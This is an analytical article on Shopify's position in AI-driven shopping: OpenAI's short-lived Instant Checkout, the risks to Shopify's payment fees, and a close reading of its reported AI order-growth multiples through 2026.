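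AI companies can also make money from advertising. *Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (Nichols, 2026) reported in September that US merchants could connect their Shopify stores to ChatGPT and advertise there. Merchants pay a commission only when someone buys, but they may pay for an ad that produces no order. If, hypothetically, a merchant paid 50 cents per visitor and one visitor in 25 bought, each order would cost $12.50 in advertising, three times the old commission on a $100 order.

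### The rise and retreat of Instant Checkout

When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said the feature would start with Etsy's sellers and that more than a million Shopify merchants, including Glossier, SKIMS and Spanx, were "coming soon". At first, shoppers could buy only one item at a time. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), Shopify had promised sales inside ChatGPT with "no links or redirects".

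When a shopper asked ChatGPT for a gift for someone who loved ceramics, it displayed suitable products, some with a "Buy" button. The shopper pressed the button and confirmed the address and payment. The merchant's system then accepted or declined the order, took the payment and arranged delivery. For Shopify merchants, the products came from Catalog, the money went through Shopify Payments and the order appeared in the Shopify admin.

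OpenAI said it would not favour products with Instant Checkout. But when several merchants sold the same product, it considered whether each offered the feature. A merchant who refused to pay the commission could therefore lose a sale to a competitor who paid it.

Very few Shopify merchants got the chance to decide. Finkelstein put the number at about a dozen in March 2026, although Shopify had told Forrester about a month earlier that it was closer to 30. Even the higher figure was fewer than one in 33,000 of the merchants OpenAI had promised.

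Companies that did have access also sold little through the feature. An Etsy spokesperson said it had not produced a large volume of sales, although ChatGPT was sending useful traffic to Etsy's website, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026). An executive at another large retailer had said in October that the feature needed live stock data, coupons, loyalty schemes and in-store pickup, but it never got them. Low sales also meant low income for OpenAI, which would earn $40,000 on $1 million of orders at 4%.

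OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Five days earlier, OpenAI had announced a partnership with Amazon that included a $50 billion investment. The trouble with product data and the weak sales were reason enough to drop the feature, though the Amazon deal may also have influenced the decision.

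A week later, Shopify caused some confusion by emailing merchants that buyers would soon be able to "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) explained that shoppers would find the products in ChatGPT but usually pay on the merchant's own store. On a phone, the store opens in a browser within the ChatGPT app, so shoppers might feel they had never left. On a computer, it opens in a new tab.

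OpenAI also invited retailers to build their own apps inside ChatGPT. Walmart built one that lets shoppers connect their accounts and use its loyalty scheme. Modern Retail, citing The Information, wrote that Shopify had no plans to build one, and its merchants did not need to either, because Catalog already supplied their products.

The replacement suited Shopify and its merchants. Shopify still processed the payment, and a merchant on the Basic plan kept $96.80 of a $100 order instead of $92.80.

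### Depending on an AI company's choices

OpenAI withdrew its checkout 37 days after the start date in Shopify's notice to merchants, 26 January 2026. OpenAI had also decided how many merchants could join and what they paid, so neither Shopify nor a merchant could have made the channel succeed on its own. In mid-March, Digital Commerce 360 found that Shopify's web pages about the ChatGPT connection redirected to its homepage.

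Working with several AI companies protected Shopify from the worst of this. Its connections to Google and Microsoft continued, and product data still flowed to ChatGPT. A merchant who had hired someone to manage ChatGPT sales, or ordered extra stock for them, would have been less protected. Shopify's terms let AI companies leave Agentic Storefronts, and let Shopify end the service, without notice to merchants. After OpenAI's retreat, Forrester advised merchants not to rely entirely on one digital channel.

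Shopify could supply products to every leading assistant and still lose the payment fees if its partners Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each decided to handle payments themselves.

### How AI sales could avoid Shopify

Merchants can already send their product data to AI companies without using Catalog. OpenAI accepts product feeds directly from retailers and through Stripe and Salesforce, according to its March announcement, *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*. Commerce, the parent company of Shopify's competitor BigCommerce, sends product data to Perplexity and was preparing to send it to Google. Like Shopify's Agentic plan, Commerce's service is open to merchants who run their stores on other software.

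If a merchant sends its feed elsewhere, Shopify still processes the order when the feed leads a shopper to a Shopify store. The greater risk to Shopify is that another company processes the payment. OpenAI said merchants who already used Stripe could accept payments from agents by adding as little as one line of code, and PayPal offers its own route into Copilot.

How much Shopify would lose depends on where the order goes. According to First Pier, if a merchant uses Shopify's checkout with another payment company, Shopify charges a separate fee of 2% on the Basic plan and 0.2% on Shopify Plus. The table shows what Shopify would receive from a $100 order, excluding subscriptions and any other platform or channel fees.

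| Where the buyer pays | Merchant on Basic | Merchant on Shopify Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify's checkout, through Shopify Payments | $3.20 | $2.45 |
| Shopify's checkout, through another payment company | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| An AI company's checkout, outside Shopify | $0 | $0 |

Shopify's profit would fall by less than these amounts suggest, because it pays banks and card networks out of the $3.20 but not out of the $2. Still, the fee offers little protection on Shopify Plus, the plan used by many of the larger businesses that produce most of Shopify's sales.

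Paul Drecksler argued in Shopifreaks' *Shopify thinks it’s immune to agentic commerce, but is it?* (2026) that an AI company could easily take over the checkout. He already sends products from several Shopify stores to Amazon, which takes the payment. He saw no reason ChatGPT couldn't do the same, especially if OpenAI gave merchants an incentive.

The open protocol adds a different risk for Shopify because it removes one reason for merchants to stay. If Shopify had private connections to every AI assistant, a merchant would lose them by moving to another store platform. With UCP, the merchant can move to any platform that supports the standard and remain accessible to the same AI assistants. UCP does not let a merchant avoid Shopify's fees while staying on Shopify.

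Shoppers might also stop visiting online stores. A merchant that gets most of its orders from chats may not want to pay for a carefully designed website or a more expensive Shopify plan. BetaKit warned that Shopify could fall behind if competitors such as Amazon prepared for this and Shopify didn't.

### Shopify's reply

Finkelstein told investors on the same early 2026 call that "LLMs do not bypass Shopify's checkout." He said that however shoppers found their products, merchants would still need shipping, payments, inventory and analytics, which he called "the stuff below the surface". He also expects online stores to survive. He told Modern Retail that a brand's store is its home, where it shows its products and shares its news, while AI tools are additional places to sell.

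The way agents buy from Shopify stores today is good evidence for this. Orders from ChatGPT, the browser agents Southern described and even Amazon's Buy for Me all go through the merchant's own checkout, where Shopify can still collect its usual fees.

Drecksler doubted that Shopify's behind-the-scenes work would protect it for long. He argued that Shopify often just connects merchants to other companies that handle shipping, inventory and analytics, and that OpenAI could connect to those companies too. OpenAI may be able to do that, but it would be a lot of work for a company that had struggled to get 30 Shopify merchants selling through its checkout.

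A bigger weakness in Finkelstein's reply is that it combines services that earn money in different ways. A merchant could keep paying Shopify's monthly subscription to track stock and study sales while an AI company processed the payments. The merchant would still need Shopify, but Shopify would lose the part of its income that grows with each sale.

Large brands could arrange a bypass most easily, since an AI company might negotiate with them directly, but they may account for only a small share of Shopify's orders. Digital Commerce 360 estimated that the 118 Shopify users among North America's 2,000 largest online retailers sold $10.5 billion online in 2025. That is less than 3% of the $378 billion in orders that Shopify processed worldwide, although the two figures measure sales slightly differently. To take a large share of Shopify's payments, an AI company would have to win over many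 smaller merchants, probably with help from a company like Stripe that already serves them.

OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and Stripe's help with Instant Checkout, but the feature still failed, partly because few people wanted to buy in a chat. Shopify's position in 2026 therefore depended on shoppers' habits as well as on the difficulty of running a shop. If people become comfortable paying inside an assistant, AI companies will have a stronger reason to build their own checkout.

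## What the order figures show

Far more people now buy from Shopify's merchants after using an AI service than at the start of 2025. But Shopify reports that growth as a multiple, such as "11x", without giving the number or value of the orders. Most of the orders seem to come from people who clicked through to a shop and paid there rather than inside a chat.

### Six figures in twelve months

Between November 2025 and November 2026, Shopify gave six figures for the growth in AI orders. Shopify (2025) announced the first on its third-quarter 2025 investor call, and Modern Retail published the second in its January interview with Finkelstein. The Logic (2026) reported the third, from a call in February. Digital Commerce 360 quoted the fourth, from the call on 5 May. Shopify (2026) gave the fifth on its August call, and Rijo reported the sixth on 3 November.

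| Date | Growth in AI orders | Period | Type of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | "orders attributed to AI searches up like 11x" | Since January 2025 | Call transcript |
| January 2026 | "14x more orders coming from agents compared to last year" | January 2025 to January 2026 | Interview |
| February 2026 | Up 15 times (paraphrase) | Since January 2025 | News report of a call |
| May 2026 | "orders from AI-powered searches have increased nearly 13x" | First quarter of 2026 against first quarter of 2025 | Call, quoted in the press |
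| August 2026 | Orders and traffic "tripled year-over-year" | Second quarter of 2026 against second quarter of 2025 | Call transcript |
| November 2026 | Up 3.3 times (paraphrase) | Third quarter of 2026 against third quarter of 2025 | News report of the results |

The first three figures measure growth since January 2025, while the others compare a whole quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. The 11 and the 13 therefore don't show that growth sped up.

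The usual rise in shopping over the year explains little of the elevenfold increase since January. PYMNTS reported merchant sales of $101 billion for the first quarter of 2026, up 35%, which implies about $75 billion a year earlier. By the third quarter of 2025, sales had reached $92 billion, 23% more than in the first quarter.

The January and February figures may be the same. "14x more" strictly means 15 times as many, although people often use it to mean 14 times as many.

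One report from February conflicts with Shopify's other statements about the size of the base. Ottawa Business Journal's *Shopify sees jump in number of sales AI searches are generating* quoted Finkelstein as saying of the fifteenfold growth, "Now, that's not a small base, but that's still a really big jump". The "but" would make more sense if he had said it *was* a small base, so the reporter may have misheard him. In August he said the volume was "still small relative to our massive GMV", and Rijo reports that in November Shopify again described the base as small without quantifying it.

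### Orders in a chat and orders after a click

Shopify's multiples do not separate orders that shoppers pay for inside an AI assistant from orders they place on a shop's website after following a link from one. Orders paid for inside Copilot count as AI orders. "Orders attributed to AI searches" also appears to include sales where a shopper asks ChatGPT for a sunscreen, follows a link and pays on the shop's website, even though no agent has bought anything.

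The dates suggest that clicks produced most of the early growth. Orders had already risen elevenfold by November 2025, two months before Shopify and Google announced UCP. Finkelstein estimated that even in March 2026 only about a dozen Shopify merchants were using agentic commerce technology. On the November call, Colin Sebastian, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, asked what Shopify had observed in its first transactions through OpenAI. Finkelstein responded by citing the general growth in AI traffic and orders, "outside of even OpenAI".

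The largest multiples are therefore evidence that people use AI to find products, but we can learn almost nothing from them about checkout through UCP or Copilot. The later figures may include more purchases made in chats, because Microsoft and Google had opened their checkouts to more merchants by then.

Attributing orders to AI is also imprecise. Someone might discover a sunscreen in ChatGPT on a phone, then type the shop's name into a laptop that evening. Unless Shopify can connect the two visits, it would miss AI's part in the sale. Another shopper who has already chosen the sunscreen might use ChatGPT only to find the shop, and AI would get credit for a sale that would have happened anyway.

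Shopify's traffic and order figures suggest, though only roughly, that AI visitors became more likely to buy. By November 2025, traffic from AI had grown sevenfold since January and orders had grown elevenfold, so orders per visit had risen by about 57% (11 ÷ 7 = 1.57). In the first quarter of 2026, traffic was up eightfold and orders nearly thirteenfold from a year earlier, which implies a rise of about 60% in orders per visit.

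In the second quarter, traffic and orders both tripled from a year earlier, so orders per visit were roughly unchanged. AI visitors may have become much more likely to buy in early 2025 and changed little after that. But "tripled" is rounded and could hide a modest improvement, and an order paid for inside a chat may not involve a visit to the shop.

### Why the multiple fell from 13 to 3

Orders can rise in every quarter while the multiple falls sharply, because the quarter used for comparison changes each time. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

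| Illustration | Orders in 2025 | Orders in 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Second quarter | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Third quarter | 6 | 19.8 | 3.3 |

In this example, the multiple drops from 13 to 3 because orders had already jumped from 1 to 5 in spring 2025. Orders in 2026 still rise from 13 to 15.

Shopify's actual AI orders followed this pattern only if those in the second quarter of 2025 were at least 4.3 times those in the first (13 ÷ 3). If they were only three times as high, orders would have fallen by about 30% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Outsiders cannot rule out such a fall without the quarterly counts.

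The third-quarter figures are more reassuring. By early 2026, AI orders were about 15 times their January 2025 level. If they averaged eight times that level in the third quarter of 2025, an invented but moderate guess, then 3.3-fold growth would put them at about 26 times the January level in the third quarter of 2026. They would be lower than at the start of 2026 only if the 2025 average was below about 4.5 (15 ÷ 3.3). That seems unlikely, since Finkelstein put orders at 11 times their January level just after the 2025 quarter ended. AI orders probably grew during 2026, even if they dipped in the spring.

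The rise in the multiple from 3 to 3.3 is too small to show that growth accelerated, because Shopify could have described a 3.2-fold increase as "tripled".

### How large AI orders might be

Merchants sold $119.1 billion through Shopify in the third quarter of 2026, up from $92.0 billion a year earlier. An outsider would need to know AI's share in at least one of the two quarters to work out how much of that came from AI.

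As an illustration, suppose AI orders were 0.5% of the total in the third quarter of 2025. They then grew 3.3 times while all orders grew 29%:

0.5% × 3.3 ÷ 1.29 = 1.3%.

AI orders would have more than tripled but would still make up only about one in 78 orders. The next table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger starting share. All three starting shares are invented, and the dollar values assume that AI orders have the same average value as other orders.

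| Assumed AI share, third quarter of 2025 | AI share a year later | AI sales a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.13% | $0.15 billion |
| 0.5% | 1.3% | $1.5 billion |
| 2% | 5.1% | $6.1 billion |

The reported multiple fits all three rows equally well, although the largest amount is 40 times the smallest.

Shopify does publish dollar values for other parts of its business. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, it said buyers had spent $35 billion through Shop Pay. It could presumably give a similar figure for AI orders, and a large one would be good publicity.

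Some publications have nevertheless credited AI with Shopify's overall growth. PYMNTS wrote that the AI figures "drove" the company's strongest quarterly revenue growth in more than four years, and Retail TouchPoints' headline on the second quarter credited AI with a 34% rise in revenue. In the 0.5% illustration, AI orders would account for about $1.1 billion, or 4%, of the $27.1 billion increase in merchant sales.

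Shopify's growth also hardly changed as the AI multiple rose and fell. Rijo reports that merchant sales grew 30% in each of the first three quarters of 2026, after adjusting for exchange rates. The Logic wrote in February that agentic commerce had not yet meaningfully affected Shopify's bottom line. In August the company's chief financial officer, Jeff Hoffmeister, said any faster growth in online shopping from AI would be "upside to our underlying growth story", according to Retail TouchPoints.

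### New buyers

Shopify says AI is especially good at bringing merchants new customers. In May, it said orders from new buyers came through AI searches at nearly twice the rate they came through traditional unpaid search. In August, Finkelstein made the same claim but compared AI with "other channels".

He did not define the rate, but it probably means the share of orders placed by people who have not bought from the shop before. If first-time customers placed 25% of a shop's orders from ordinary search, they would place nearly 50% of its orders from AI.

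The comparison with search is more useful than the one with "other channels", which could include emails to existing customers and visits from people who type in the shop's address. Those naturally produce few new buyers. Search is closer to AI, but many people also use it to find a shop they already know. If they only want to reorder a favourite sunscreen, they have little reason to ask a chatbot for recommendations.

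A merchant can also gain a customer without Shopify gaining an order. If ChatGPT sends someone to a small sunscreen brand instead of the larger Shopify store where they usually shop, the small brand gains a customer but Shopify processes the same number of orders.

Finkelstein argued that AI adds to search instead of replacing it. He said that visits from traditional search had grown 1.3 times in two years and still made up about a third of all visits to Shopify stores. These figures show that search has not collapsed, but they don't show how many AI shoppers would otherwise have used a search engine, because search visits might have grown faster without AI.

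### Less popular products

In the second quarter of 2026, 75% of AI orders came from outside Shopify's 100 most popular product categories. Finkelstein's examples included a dog harness for French bulldogs and a reef-safe sunscreen that leaves no white cast. He used them, like the car seat, to argue that agents match products to detailed needs, while search engines favour popular products.

That is a plausible advantage for specialised products, but the 75% is hard to interpret without the equivalent share for all Shopify orders. AI makes little difference if 70% of all orders come from outside the top 100 categories, but a large one if only 40% do. The top 100 are also only about 1% of the categories in Shopify's taxonomy, so a product just outside them may still be common.

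Finkelstein also said that the smaller brands that make up most of Shopify's merchants had benefited disproportionately. But large businesses can sell products in unusual categories too, as when a large pet retailer sells harnesses for French bulldogs. PYMNTS reports that Shopify's fastest-growing group in the first quarter of 2026 was merchants with annual sales above $25 million, so any help that AI gave small shops was not enough to make them grow faster than the large ones.

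### Evidence from outside Shopify

Many people say they are willing to use AI while shopping. In a November 2025 KPMG survey cited by BetaKit, 78% of Canadians said they were likely to use AI before choosing where to shop, although worries about privacy and control held some back. In Shopify's own survey before the 2025 holiday season, about 64% of shoppers said they were likely to use AI to some extent when buying. Neither survey predicts how many orders AI will produce, because someone who asks a chatbot to compare two coats and then buys one in a department store would fit both answers.

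ChatGPT was more useful to Etsy and Walmart for sending shoppers to their websites than for selling in the chat. This is consistent with Shopify's growth coming mainly from people who clicked through to a shop, but it cannot confirm the size of that growth.

The growth multiple will be harder to sustain in the 2026 holiday season, because AI orders had already risen at least elevenfold from January 2025 by the comparison period. Growth of two or three times from that base could still add many more orders than the thirteenfold growth reported in May. Shopify published its results for the last quarter of 2025 in February, so on the same timetable, figures covering Black Friday and Christmas 2026 would arrive in early 2027.

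### The distance to the 2030 forecast

Morgan Stanley expects US shoppers to spend $190 billion to $385 billion a year through AI agents by 2030. If Shopify's merchants won 14% of that, roughly their claimed share of US online retail, they would sell about $27 billion to $54 billion a year through agents.

How far off that is depends on the starting share, which Shopify has not published. With a starting share of 0.5%, the earlier illustration gives AI sales of about $6 billion a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, and those sales would have to grow four to nine times to match the forecast. With 0.05%, they would have to grow roughly 44 to 89 times. With 2%, Shopify's merchants would already be close to the lower end of the forecast.

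The comparison is approximate because Shopify's AI orders come from around the world, while the forecast covers the United States. The definition of an agentic shopper matters even more. Counting only purchases that an agent completes would leave out orders from people who get a recommendation from ChatGPT and then pay on the shop's website, which is how most of Shopify's AI orders seem to happen.
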